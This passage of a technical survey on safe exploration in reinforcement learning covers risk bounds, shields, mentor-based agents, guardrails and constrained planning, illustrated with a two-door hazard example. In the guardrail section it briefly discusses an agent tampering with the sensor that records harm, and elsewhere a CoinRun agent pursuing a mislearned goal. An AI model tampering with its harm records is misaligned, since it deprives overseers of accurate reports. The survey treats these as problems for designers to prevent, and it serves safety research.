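If the accuracy is only 0.763, opening a door at a lead of two reports carries a risk of 0.088. A limit of 0.05 therefore requires a lead of three, which lowers the worst-case risk to 0.029. If the true accuracy is 0.85, requiring a lead of three instead of two raises the average number of listens from 2.68 to 4.24, and the actual risk is only 0.0055, about a ninth of the limit.

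The agent can reduce this waste without taking any extra risk, as long as it knows that its hearing is better than chance. If its accuracy is p, two reports agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agent that waits for a lead of three always hears at least two reports, so every run provides one such pair without extra listening. If 745 of the first 1,000 pairs agree, the same inequality implies that the rate of agreement is at least 0.706, and so the accuracy is at least 0.821. The risk at a lead of two is then at most 0.045, so the agent may start opening doors at that lead.

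The confidence level is separate from the risk limit. If the technician's 200 trials were misleadingly good, every later run may exceed the limit, because they all rely on the same mistake. The agent has also used two bounds, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, so its overall confidence is only 90%. To keep it at 95%, the designer would have to make each bound stricter.

### Shields built from estimated probabilities

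*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* adapts the probabilistic shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues to cases where each transition probability is known only to lie within an interval. The original shield checks that the average of the next states' risk limits doesn't exceed the current limit. The robust version applies the same check to the highest average that any probabilities within the intervals could produce.

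Suppose the current limit is 0.04, and an action leads either to a state with a limit of 0.01 or to one with a limit of 0.20. If the second outcome has an estimated probability of 0.10, the average is 0.029 and the original shield allows the action. If the data are also consistent with a probability of 0.20, the worst-case average is 0.048 and the robust shield blocks it.

The method samples every action in every state and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval for each transition. These intervals use the exact binomial distribution and are usually narrower than Hoeffding's. For the 200 trials at the doors, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is about 0.80, which is still slightly too low for a lead of two. All the intervals have to be correct at once, so with 10,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval is allowed only a 0.000005 probability of being wrong.

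If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows meets the risk limit in the real environment, both during and after training. A second theorem bounds the reward lost to caution, and this bound tightens as the intervals narrow.

The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With few samples, the method sometimes couldn't build a shield, because no policy met the limit in the worst model. With many samples, the learner earned almost as much reward as one whose shield used the true probabilities. A shield that treated the estimates as exact often broke the limit at small and moderate sample sizes. The safety figures come from only 15 evaluation runs per configuration, repeated with three random seeds, so the theorem is better evidence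 for the robust shield than the experiments.

The main limitation is that the samples in the experiments came from a simulator, which tried every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. Collecting the same data on a real machine would have caused the disasters that the shield is meant to prevent. The method therefore makes training safe once the data exist, but it doesn't provide a safe way to collect them.

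### Expanding outward from a safe policy

To collect the data safely as well, *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) starts from a small set of policies known to be safe. In each run, the learner picks the policy from this set that will pass through the situations where its model is most uncertain. The new data reduce the uncertainty, so the worst-case cost of nearby policies falls and some of them enter the safe set. After a fixed number of runs, the learner stops exploring and pursues the reward.

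This is consistent with the argument of Shi and colleagues that a robot can't learn whether a ramp is safe without using it, because the two rest on different assumptions. The proof for ActSafe assumes that the environment responds smoothly, with a known bound on its complexity, so what happens at one speed helps predict what happens at a slightly higher speed. Evidence from safe actions can then show that similar actions are safe. If nothing the robot can safely do resembles using the ramp, the safe set never grows to include it.

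With high probability, every policy used in training keeps the expected cost within its limit. After enough runs, the learner also finds a policy almost as good as the best one it can reach by such expansion. The number of runs required by the proof may be very large, since it grows at least with the sixth power of the length of a run, so doubling the length multiplies the number by 64 or more.

In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no cost during ten runs of exploration. A version without pessimism incurred costs but ended with a higher reward.

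ActSafe may perform its actual task very badly while it explores. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine exploring and earning reward in an algorithm called SOOPER. It starts with a cautious "prior" policy, trained in a simulator or on old data. At each step, the learner may take its own action a in state s only if

cost so far + γᵗ × Q(s, a) < d

Here d is the cost limit, and Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action now and following the prior policy afterwards. Otherwise, the prior policy chooses the action. This resembles the running allowance of Ho and colleagues, but with a known way to finish the run. Finding the worst model exactly would be intractable, so SOOPER adds a penalty to the cost wherever its model is uncertain.

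The learner plans in its own model, where a simulated run ends as soon as the prior policy would have to take over. The learner then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from there, so it has a reason to avoid needing the prior policy when it can safely do better. A bonus for visiting uncertain states also makes it explore.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy used in training meets the cost limit and total regret grows more slowly than the number of runs. The proof assumes smoothness and also that, from every state, the prior policy's cost is no higher than the best safe policy's. This is a strong assumption for a prior policy trained in an imperfect simulator, because the learner may take the system to states where nobody has tested that policy.

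In tests on five simulated tasks, where the prior policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics, SOOPER was the only one of four algorithms that met the cost limit throughout training on every task. It was also trained on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to get past three tyres at 60 decisions per second. In five repetitions, the car roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and kept within the cost limit. The versions of SOOPER in these experiments measure uncertainty by the disagreement among an ensemble of neural networks, so the guarantee depends on how well that disagreement reflects the real errors.

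Both algorithms limit expected cost, not the probability of disaster. The method described earlier for converting between the two doesn't work with discounting, which the proof for SOOPER relies on. Wendl and colleagues leave limiting the probability of entering particular states to future work.

### When the data don't identify the state

The proofs so far assume that the learner observes the state. If the state is hidden, the learner can't count how often one state leads to another, and very different models may fit its observations equally well. An extreme case is the agent that doesn't know whether its hearing is right 85% of the time or wrong 85% of the time. Listening never rules out either model, so a pessimistic agent never opens a door.

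One response is to treat the recent history as the state. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) uses the last l actions and l + 1 observations and discards everything older. The agent can see this window, so the constrained POMDP becomes a constrained MDP with finitely many states.

Discarding old observations does little harm if they have stopped mattering. The proof assumes this in the form of "filter stability". If two agents with different beliefs take the same action and receive the same observation, the distance between their beliefs must shrink by at least a fixed fraction κ. Using the window then changes the expected reward or cost of a policy by at most

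error(l) = 2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)²

With κ = 0.5, γ = 0.95 and a cost of at most 1 per step, a window of 14 actions brings the error below 0.05. But with five observations and four actions, as in the paper's test problem, there are more than 8 × 10¹⁸ such windows. A shorter window might work well in practice, but the proven bound on its error would be much larger.

The doors violate the assumption. Suppose one agent has heard "hazard on the left" once and another has heard it twice, so their probabilities for a hazard on the right are 0.15 and 0.030. If both now hear "hazard on the right", the probabilities rise to 0.50 and 0.15, and the gap grows from 0.12 to 0.35. Filter stability suits environments that keep changing, where old observations go out of date. When a hazard stays in one place, an early observation can remain useful for the whole run.

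### Safe on average over training

Zaccaria and colleagues' learner weights cost by a multiplier λ, as in the Lagrangian methods described earlier, and adjusts both its policy and λ in each training round.

After K rounds, the proven bounds on the average loss of reward and the average excess cost have one part that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K and another that doesn't, which comes from the window and from errors in estimating each policy's value. A designer can compensate for the window by lowering the cost limit by error(l), because any policy that meets the lower limit in the window model also meets the original limit in the POMDP. Zaccaria and colleagues describe their result as the first of its kind for learning in constrained POMDPs.

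The method doesn't guarantee safety during learning, or even for the final policy. The average cost over rounds can meet the limit even if half the policies have zero expected cost and the other half have twice the limit. The first policy chooses its actions at random, with λ set to zero. Zaccaria and colleagues acknowledge that neither the individual policies nor the last one has a guarantee, and they name safe exploration as a goal for future work. A designer could store all the policies and draw one at random before each run. The expected cost of a run would then equal the average, but some runs would still use a policy far over the limit.

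They tested the method in a 7 × 7 grid where the agent must reach a goal without spending too much time in unsafe cells. Excess cost and lost reward were both close to zero, and longer windows reduced them further. In the main experiment, however, the program calculated each policy's value exactly instead of estimating it from samples, so the results support the analysis of the window but give little evidence of how well the method learns from data.

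### Predicting observations instead of states

Another approach, the predictive state representation, avoids hidden states by describing the agent's situation as the probability of each future sequence of observations for each sequence of actions. In the doors example, a second report agrees with the first with probability 0.745. After two agreeing reports, a third agrees with probability 0.829. An agent can learn these probabilities by counting, without a model of what produces the reports.

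Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Tensor Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space*, use such predictions for continuous systems, where an exact belief is often too hard to compute. They estimate the predictions with kernel methods, which generalise from similar histories. They aim to learn a policy that, with probability at least 1 − δ, earns within ε of the best possible reward and exceeds the cost limit by at most ε. They report that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially.

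The stated condition allows a chance of failure and a small excess, although they describe this as safety "almost surely". It also applies only to the learned policy, so it is weaker than a condition on every policy used to collect the data.

The method assumes that the observations contain enough information to recover the distribution over hidden states. It therefore doesn't apply to the agent with doubtful hearing, because that agent couldn't identify the fatal door even if it predicted future reports perfectly.

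### Records from someone who could see more

If trying actions is dangerous, a designer may prefer to learn from an expert's records. These can be badly misleading if the expert saw something the records omit. Suppose she looks through a window, sees which side the hazard is on and opens the other door. The log contains only the door she opened and what happened. After 10,000 runs, it contains about 5,000 openings of the left door and no deaths, so a 95% Hoeffding bound puts the risk of opening that door at no more than 0.017, although the risk is 0.5 for an agent that can't look through the window.

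More data would make this worse, because the interval would shrink around the wrong number. Jing and Nakahira (2025), in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, express the problem with two formulas. Let w be the hidden condition and π(a | w) the probability that the expert takes action a when she sees it. For a given visible state, the log and the agent's own experience have different probabilities for the next state s′:

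log: Σ P(w) π(a | w) P(s′ | a, w) / Σ P(w) π(a | w)

agent: Σ P(w) P(s′ | a, w)

Both sums run over w. The log gives more weight to conditions in which the expert chose the action, and a good expert chooses the action when it is safe.

The remedy they use comes from causal inference. It requires a recorded variable m, called a mediator, that carries the whole effect of the action. For a car, this might be the measured brake pressure, if the state of the road affects how the car slows down but not the pressure itself. The "front-door" formula then recovers the probability that applies to the agent:

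P(s′ | agent takes a) = Σₘ P(m | a) Σₐ′ P(a′) P(s′ | a′, m)

All the probabilities on the right come from the log, for the current visible state. The formula first calculates how the action changes the mediator, then how the mediator changes the outcome. The second step averages over all the actions a′ that the expert might have taken, which removes the effect of what she saw.

### A certificate for hidden conditions

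Jing and Nakahira use the corrected probabilities to decide which actions to allow. They choose a reference policy whose probability of staying safe for the whole run is more than 1 − ε. For each action, the learner estimates the probability of staying safe if the agent takes that action now and follows the reference policy afterwards. The agent may take an action only if this probability is at least as high as the reference policy's.

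At least one action always passes, because the best action can't be worse than the average of those the reference policy might take. On average, therefore, the estimated probability of finishing safely never falls from one step to the next. If it starts above 1 − ε, the agent meets that limit over the whole run, although it may have to accept a higher risk after bad luck.

In Jing and Nakahira's simulation, a car on a road of varying slipperiness must keep to a changing speed limit for ten steps, with an allowed risk of 0.2. The logged driver could see how slippery the road was and braked harder on slippery stretches. The certificate met this requirement, while a barrier-function controller that used the uncorrected logs did not. But Jing and Nakahira supplied the certificate with an unbiased estimate of the probabilities instead of estimating them from the logs. The simulation therefore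 tests the rule for choosing actions but not the causal correction.

The certificate also requires the hidden condition to be memoryless, meaning that the past adds no information about it beyond what the current visible state provides. A gust of wind may come close to meeting this requirement, but a patch of ice several metres long doesn't, and neither does a hazard that stays behind the same door.

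### Learned states without a guarantee

Methods that learn from camera images usually lack safety proofs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind et al., 2022) introduced Safe SLAC, which learns a compact "latent" state from images, then trains a policy on this state while penalising its estimated future cost. This can reduce violations, but it doesn't limit how many occur while the latent state and the cost estimate are still poor.

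The image-based version of ActSafe has the same weakness. Like the original, it is pessimistic: it learns several latent models and evaluates each policy by the most pessimistic of them. It needs 200,000 steps of experience before the safety requirement applies, because networks with random weights can't predict what is dangerous. After that, in three simulated navigation tasks, it still committed some violations, but far fewer than the other methods that As and colleagues tested. Its reward was slightly below that of the best competitor. Those initial steps are less than 5% of the data, but a real robot would need a padded room or close supervision during them.

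SOOPER also met its cost limit in a cart-and-pole task with images, using three consecutive frames at a time. This is a very short version of the history window. It shows how fast the pole is moving, which a single frame can't, but it wouldn't help with an obstacle that had left the picture ten frames earlier. Comparing several models may not help with such an obstacle either. If a safe situation and a fatal one produce the same images, models trained on the same data may all make the same mistake, and their agreement would be mistaken for certainty.

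## Hazards the model does not contain

The methods described so far protect an agent only from hazards that appear in its list of transitions or its set of candidate models. Suppose the room with the two doors also has a lever. The agent's model doesn't include the lever, and each pull is fatal with probability 0.01. Without trying the lever or asking someone, the agent can't tell whether it is deadly, useless or the best thing in the room.

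### Why an optimal learner keeps pulling the lever

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an asymptotically optimal learner, one whose behavior approaches the best possible over time, will keep exploring until it dies. The learner assumes only that a computer can calculate its environment's probabilities, so the environment may have hidden states, changing rules and mistakes that cannot be undone.

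The learner must also be "asymptotically optimal", meaning that in each of these environments, its expected future reward approaches, with probability one, the best achievable from its current position. This is a weaker requirement than low regret, which compares the learner with what was possible at the start. A learner in a trap is asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as any learner could there.

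Even this modest requirement forces the agent to keep experimenting. Suppose it has pulled the lever 500 times, gained nothing and decided to stop. There is another possible world that behaves identically until the 501st pull, then gives the highest possible reward forever. A computer can simulate that world, so the agent has to do well there too. But its observations are the same in both worlds, so if it stops in one it stops in the other, where it falls short of the optimum forever. The same reasoning applies to every later pull. Cohen and colleagues extend it to any computable sequence of actions, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, and call the result the "Try Everything" lemma.

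If each attempt carries a risk of at least ε, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. For the lever, the chance of survival is about 0.007 after 500 pulls. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if the opportunity disappears, for instance because it can no longer reach the lever. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" once it has lost every opportunity to destroy itself, because an agent that can act freely in the real world can normally find one.

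The theorem is a warning about what designers ask for, but it doesn't predict when a particular machine will fail. An agent could meet its conditions and still work safely for longer than anyone needs it.

### Which premise to give up

Any agent that escapes the theorem must break one of its premises:

- **Every computable environment is possible.** A designer who can rule some out is back with the confidence sets of the previous section, which fail if the true environment is among those ruled out.
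- **Destruction stays within reach.** Cohen and colleagues compare the alternative to parenting, in which adults arrange a child's surroundings so that a broken arm is possible but a broken neck is not. This requires someone who already knows the hazards.
- **The agent can't obtain nearly maximal reward forever.** If it could, it would lose nothing by ceasing to explore. Designers could promise it such a reward, but that would amount to freezing its policy. The three best-known asymptotically optimal agents would carry on exploring anyway.
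- **The agent must be asymptotically optimal.** An agent that simply maximizes expected reward under its own beliefs may decide that another experiment isn't worth the cost.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the last case with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other has a prior probability of one half of never giving any reward. Otherwise, it gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. Trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward is 102/103. Another attempt then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying the second action and never learns whether that was a mistake.

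### Leaving exploration to a mentor

An agent with a mentor can aim to do at least as well as the mentor in the long run, rather than to act optimally. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, never experiments by itself. It hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from watching. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so the probability that it hands over control falls to zero.

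Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 0.2 chance of holding a trap that subtracts 30 units of reward per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than its mentor and more than the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

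However, only Mentee's exploration is safe. Otherwise it acts on its own beliefs, which may be wrong about actions the mentor never took. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this with a pessimistic agent. The agent selects its most probable world models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across these models. It defers to the mentor if every policy has a worst-case reward of zero or if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

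The protection comes from models that predict ruin after anything new. One such model agrees with the true one in every respect, except that all reward ends forever once someone pulls the lever. Until that happens, no evidence can separate the two models, so the ratio c between their probabilities stays fixed. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always takes the gloomy model into account and gives pulling the lever a value of zero. The probability that the agent will ever be the first to cause the event is then at most

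(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true model. Nobody has to describe the event in advance. There is such a bound for every event that is simple enough for the agent's class of models to detect.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the probability below 0.05 requires a β of at least 0.9999995. A long initial period under the mentor's control could help by raising w. The agent also avoids good surprises, so it would leave the lever alone even if pulling it unlocked the safe door. If the mentor causes the catastrophe once, the guarantee no longer covers that catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent can be computed in practice only for very simple classes of models.

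The theorem is also limited to events that depend only on the history and the next action. "Pulling the lever" qualifies, but "opening the door that hides the hazard" doesn't, because the hazard's location is hidden and the same history can occur with the hazard behind either door. The agent could learn at most that nobody ever opens a door when the reports are tied.

### Delegating when an action may be a trap

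Cohen and Hutter bound the risk of a new catastrophe over the agent's whole lifetime, but their results on reward and on how often the agent defers hold only in the limit. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) obtains definite bounds on both by assuming that the environment belongs to a much smaller class, a finite list of fully observed MDPs, each with finitely many states. Kosoy also assumes that the adviser never takes an action that ruins long-term reward and that, in every state, it has at least some minimum probability of taking a best action.

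The agent draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. It discards hypotheses whose probability has become very small. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it delegates the decision to the adviser.

The bounds depend on how far ahead the agent plans, measured by 1/(1 − γ). If this horizon grows 16-fold, the bound on total regret grows 8-fold and the bound on the number of delegations about doubles, so the agent needs less help per step as the horizon grows. But having ten times as many hypotheses makes both bounds more than 30 times as large. The designer must also fix the horizon in advance.

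The check relies on the agent and the adviser seeing the same state. If only the adviser can see where the hazard is, the agent will wrongly conclude that both doors are safe to open, as it would from the expert's records in the previous section. Asking more questions doesn't solve this unless the adviser also explains what the agent can't see.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues show that, in general, an algorithm that can ask a mentor for help either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They also show that when the mentor's policy comes from a class that the agent could learn if no mistake were fatal, the agent's rate of asking and its regret both fall to zero.

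*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends this to MDPs with infinitely many states and no resets. The agent assumes that what it learns in one state carries over to similar states, and it asks for help when the current state is unlike any it has seen. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut concedes that the algorithm has to measure this similarity perfectly, which is unrealistic.

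Plaut also describes how badly real detectors can do. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels with a coin at the far right learned to run to the right-hand wall, and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. His team let the agent call for an expert. Several standard novelty detectors did no better than calling at random. Calling with a fixed probability at every step was one of the two best methods, because an agent that has been running for a long time has probably gone wrong. Plaut points out that this method helps only because running to the wrong place is harmless in CoinRun.

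Partial observability makes detection even harder. In the earlier light switch example, the room looks completely familiar to an agent that can't smell gas, so the agent has no reason to ask.

Plaut reports a result with Liaw (2026) for agents without a mentor. The agent can always abstain, for a reward of zero. It tries its trained policy only within a region of situations fairly close to those it was trained on, and abstains everywhere else. Within the region, it gradually learns where to stop using the policy. The region is larger if the agent has more steps ahead. Regret grows more slowly than the number of steps if situations arrive independently and rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar. The second condition excludes abrupt hazards, such as a lever that is harmless to touch but fatal to pull.

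### Learning from one disaster of each kind

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, accept that some disasters will happen and try to prevent repeats. When an agent makes a catastrophic mistake, their method stores the state and action in a table, and a shield blocks that combination from then on. Agents can share the table, so after one car made a mistake, the whole fleet would be blocked from repeating it. In a small test environment, a learner with this shield made fewer catastrophic mistakes and earned more reward than the same learner without it. It also beat several methods designed for safe learning.

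This drops the assumption that destruction ends the learning. It works when a fleet can tolerate losing a car, but not when a hazard could destroy the fleet or kill a passenger. Shperberg and colleagues also expect rare events to follow a long-tailed distribution, in which case new kinds of disaster would keep appearing.

The table is only as accurate as the diagnosis of which action caused each crash. The last action before a crash may not be the mistake, because the crash may have become unavoidable many steps earlier. Shperberg and colleagues therefore assume that the agent receives a correct label for each action, perhaps from a simulator run backward or from accident investigators.

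Although the problem is framed as a POMDP, the table lists true states. An entry that forbids opening the left door when the hazard is on the left is no use to an agent that can't tell where the hazard is. If the table listed only the action, the agent would be permanently forbidden from opening either door after one death at each.

### Bounding harm over plausible theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that checks each action against several theories of the world. Each theory gives its own probability that the action will cause harm. The guardrail ranks the theories by their probability given the data, and keeps a theory if it holds at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability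 at least 1 − δ, at every step,

Pr(harm | action, true theory) ≤ the highest Pr(harm | action, theory) among the theories kept

The true theory is likely to stay among the theories kept, because the data it generates seldom lower its probability by much. The chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its prior value is at most δ.

Suppose the agent has three theories about the lever. It gives a probability of 0.90 to the theory that the lever is harmless, 0.08 to the theory that each pull has a 0.01 risk of harm, and 0.02 to the theory that the risk is 0.5. The average risk is about 0.011, so a guardrail that limited the average to 0.05 would allow a pull. With α = 0.01, the cautious guardrail keeps all three theories and blocks the pull because the highest risk is 0.5. With α = 0.03, it drops the third theory and allows the pull.

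For α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee applies only if the true theory had a prior probability above 0.2, which is high for a complete theory of the world. A designer could include every computable theory, but the true one would then start with a tiny probability, and α would have to be even smaller. If the true theory isn't included, there is no bound. The method can therefore deal with hazards that seem unlikely, as long as at least one of its theories includes them.

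Bengio and colleagues measured how much reward is lost by blocking actions in a game with ten slot machines, where a reward above a certain threshold causes a fatal explosion. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 steps for each setting. With α near zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, which kept both deaths and reward low. Deaths were frequent with α near one, because it blocked very little. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many deaths when the risk limit was 0.1 per action, since 25 actions at that risk would be fatal with probability 0.93.

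More data may not cure the excess caution, because some theories that fit any amount of data will still classify harmless actions as harmful. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating that these actions are harmless. They also raise the problem of an agent that interferes with the record of harm. The theories "harm occurs" and "the sensor records harm" predict the same data until the sensor fails, so the evidence can't favor the first over the second. The guardrail can keep both theories, and if tampering counts as harm under the first, the guardrail may block the agent's first attempt to tamper.

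### Exploration by the training process and by the agent

Exploration can come from the training process, which may add random noise to the agent's actions or reward novelty. It can also come from the agent, when information helps with its task, as when it listens at the doors. Random noise is fairly easy to reason about because it is acceptable wherever the environment can tolerate random actions. Exploration by a trained agent depends on the objective it has learned.

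That objective may be wrong, and the agent's own exploration won't necessarily reveal this. The CoinRun agent might search a larger level for a route to the right-hand wall. This would make it better at reaching the wall, but it would have no reason to test whether the coin was the real goal.

One could object that this has little to do with safe exploration in the usual sense of avoiding accidental disasters. An agent with exactly the right objective can still pull a fatal lever, so the two problems may deserve different names. It is also unclear why an agent trained to do well within each run would explore for the benefit of later runs. The distinction is clearest when training consists of separate runs and less clear when an agent learns continuously.

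An agent uncertain about its objective would have a reason to investigate it, for example by asking whether it should collect the coin. But the designer would still have to include the right objective among the possibilities, just as the harm bound holds only if the true theory is on its list.

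## Setting the risk limit and the search effort

With a stricter risk limit, the agent usually takes more steps to reach the target in every run. The planner also tends to need more computation before each action, because it has to look further ahead and estimate smaller probabilities.

### What an extra listen buys

At the two doors, a designer can work out the first cost exactly. Suppose the agent opens a door as soon as the reports for one side lead by k. Opposite reports cancel, so the risk depends only on the lead:

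r = 0.15ᵏ / (0.85ᵏ + 0.15ᵏ)

To find the number of listens, suppose the hazard is on the left. Each report adds 1 to the left's lead with probability 0.85 and subtracts 1 with probability 0.15, an average gain of 0.7. When the agent stops, the left's lead is k with probability 1 − r and −k with probability r, so it averages k(1 − 2r). Dividing by the gain per listen gives

average listens = k(1 − 2r) / 0.7

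| Required lead | Risk | Average listens | Extra listens per disaster prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 2.68 | 14 |
| 3 | 0.0055 | 4.24 | 63 |
| 4 | 0.00097 | 5.70 | 326 |

The last column compares each row with the one above. Over 1,000 runs, raising the lead from two to three takes about 1,550 more listens and prevents about 25 disasters, or 63 listens per disaster prevented. These ratios are also the values of λ at which a planner that penalizes disasters changes its plan.

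On a graph of risk against the number of listens, the curve drops steeply at first, then flattens and never reaches zero. Beyond the first few points, cutting the risk to a tenth always takes about 1.9 more listens. If the agent's hearing were right only 65% of the time, the same reduction would take about 12.4 more, so improving the sensor may be a more efficient way to meet a strict limit than listening longer.

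The required lead must be a whole number, but the agent can reach intermediate risk levels by choosing at random between two rules. For a run-level limit of 0.01, it uses a lead of two in 18% of runs and a lead of three in the rest, which takes 3.95 listens on average. Each mixture of two neighbouring rules lies on the straight line between their points. A history-level limit of 0.01 rules out the mixture, so the agent must wait for a lead of three every time.

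### Keeping the whole curve in the search tree

For larger problems, nobody can write the curve down in advance. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) describes a tree search that estimates a curve at every node. UCT is the usual name for tree search with a bonus for rarely tried actions. Each point on a node's curve pairs an expected cost with the highest expected reward available at that cost.

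The planner builds the curves from the bottom of the tree up. The agent can't choose the outcome of an action, so a plan needs one point from the curve of each possible outcome. The planner weights these points by the outcomes' probabilities and adds the immediate cost and reward. The agent can choose its action, so the planner then pools the points for all the actions and drops any that a mixture of others would match or beat.

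The doors fit this scheme if the planner treats the belief as the state. After one report, the agent can open a door at a risk of 0.15. If it listens again, the two reports agree with probability 0.745, and it can then open a door at a risk of 0.030. If they disagree, it is back at even odds and can either follow the next report or keep listening until one door has a lead of two. Following the next report gives an overall risk of 0.061 after 1.26 further listens on average, and waiting for a lead of two gives 0.030 after 1.68. The planner can drop the option of following the next report, because it lies exactly on the line between opening now and waiting for a lead of two.

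To choose an action, the planner mixes the points just below and just above the cost limit so that the expected cost equals the limit. At the doors, a limit of 0.05 gives the same weighted coin as before. If every point is above the limit, the planner takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

The planner then updates the limit to match the point its plan had assigned to the outcome that occurred. Kurečka and colleagues give an example in which skipping this update makes the planner exceed its limit. The limit is 0.5, and an action leads with equal probability to a state where a cost of 1 is unavoidable or to one where the agent has a choice. In expectation, the unavoidable cost uses up the whole limit, so the agent should accept no cost in the other state. But C-POMCP keeps the limit at 0.5 there, and the total expected cost is 0.75.

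They compared the three planners on grid worlds with traps and on a model of Manhattan traffic, where the agent decides which maintenance jobs to accept. Hitting a trap can end the run in the Avoid grid worlds but only adds a cost in the SoftAvoid ones. For the longest time allowed per decision, the table gives the share of test settings in which the average cost over 300 runs was within the limit.

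| Task | C-POMCP | RAMCP | Threshold UCT | Simulations per decision, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid, large maps | 77% | 40% | 76% | 2,634; 1,378; 1,017 |
| SoftAvoid, small maps | 92% | 70% | 96% | 2,117; 5,812; 574 |
| SoftAvoid, large maps | 91% | 52% | 81% | 2,587; 1,458; 1,042 |
| Manhattan | 94% | 25% | 75% | 349; 427; 387 |

C-POMCP looks safest in Manhattan, but it refused almost all the jobs and earned as little as a tenth as much as Threshold UCT. The measure also penalizes a planner that uses its whole allowance, since random variation will push its average above the limit about half the time. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a statistical test, Threshold UCT passed in 94% to 100% of settings on these four tasks. That tolerance would be far too generous for a fatal hazard with a limit of 0.05.

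Search effort mattered for safety as well as for reward. On the large Avoid maps, Threshold UCT met the limit in only 49% of settings when it had time for 283 simulations per decision. This is partly because it gives each new node a point with zero cost, so branches it has hardly explored look safe. Kurečka and colleagues prove that, for any chosen margin, enough simulations will keep the expected cost from exceeding the limit by more than that margin, but they don't say how many are enough.

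Threshold UCT assumes that the agent observes its state, so the planner can improve its estimates for a state by pooling data from every simulation that takes an action there, anywhere in the tree. Two histories that end in the same observation may lead to different beliefs, so a POMDP planner can't pool their data this way. It has to update each belief exactly, as RAMCP does, or estimate each curve from fewer samples.

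Averaging over hidden states can also conceal danger. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) points out that the expected cost of a step can be low even when a significant part of the belief lies on high-cost states, and replaces it with the average cost over the worst part of the belief. At the doors, opening at a lead of two has an expected cost of 0.030, but an average cost of 0.30 over the worst tenth of the belief. An existing planner can use the new cost without any other change, but this doesn't limit the probability of disaster over a run.

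### The cheapest route with no risk

When the agent can reach the target with no risk, it remains to minimize the expected cost of doing so, a problem Chatterjee and colleagues study in *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs*. If every step costs at least 1, a policy that might never reach the target has infinite expected cost. Minimizing expected cost therefore ensures that the agent reaches the target with probability one, without a separate constraint.

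Their algorithm first computes the winning region and its allowed actions, which can take exponential time. It then calculates U, the highest expected cost of choosing allowed actions at random, over all starting points in the region. Next, it finds the lowest-cost plan of k steps that uses only allowed actions, and calculates αₖ, the probability that this plan does not reach the target within k steps. If αₖ × U is at most the acceptable error ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it increases k by one and plans again.

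The agent follows the final plan for k steps and then, if necessary, chooses at random among the allowed actions. The plan's cost over k steps can't exceed the optimal total cost, and the random phase adds at most αₖ × U on average, so the expected total cost is within ε of the optimum.

In the misted-window example, a look shows the hazard one time in ten, and each look or door opening counts as one step. The policy with the fewest steps takes 11 on average. Choosing at random among the allowed actions takes 12, because the agent sometimes looks again after it knows the answer. For an error of 0.1, the algorithm can stop at k = 47, while the general bound, U²/ε, would allow up to 1,440 steps.

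This works only for positive costs. If some steps can have a negative cost, no algorithm can even approximate the optimal expected cost for every POMDP. In the proof, the agent can repeat a gamble as often as it likes before going to the target. It chooses a string of symbols, and its total cost falls by 1 if a probabilistic automaton accepts the string and rises by 1 if not. If the automaton accepts some string with probability above one half, repeating that string pushes the expected cost below any bound. Otherwise, the agent should go straight to the target at a cost of 1. No algorithm can decide, for every automaton, whether such a string exists.

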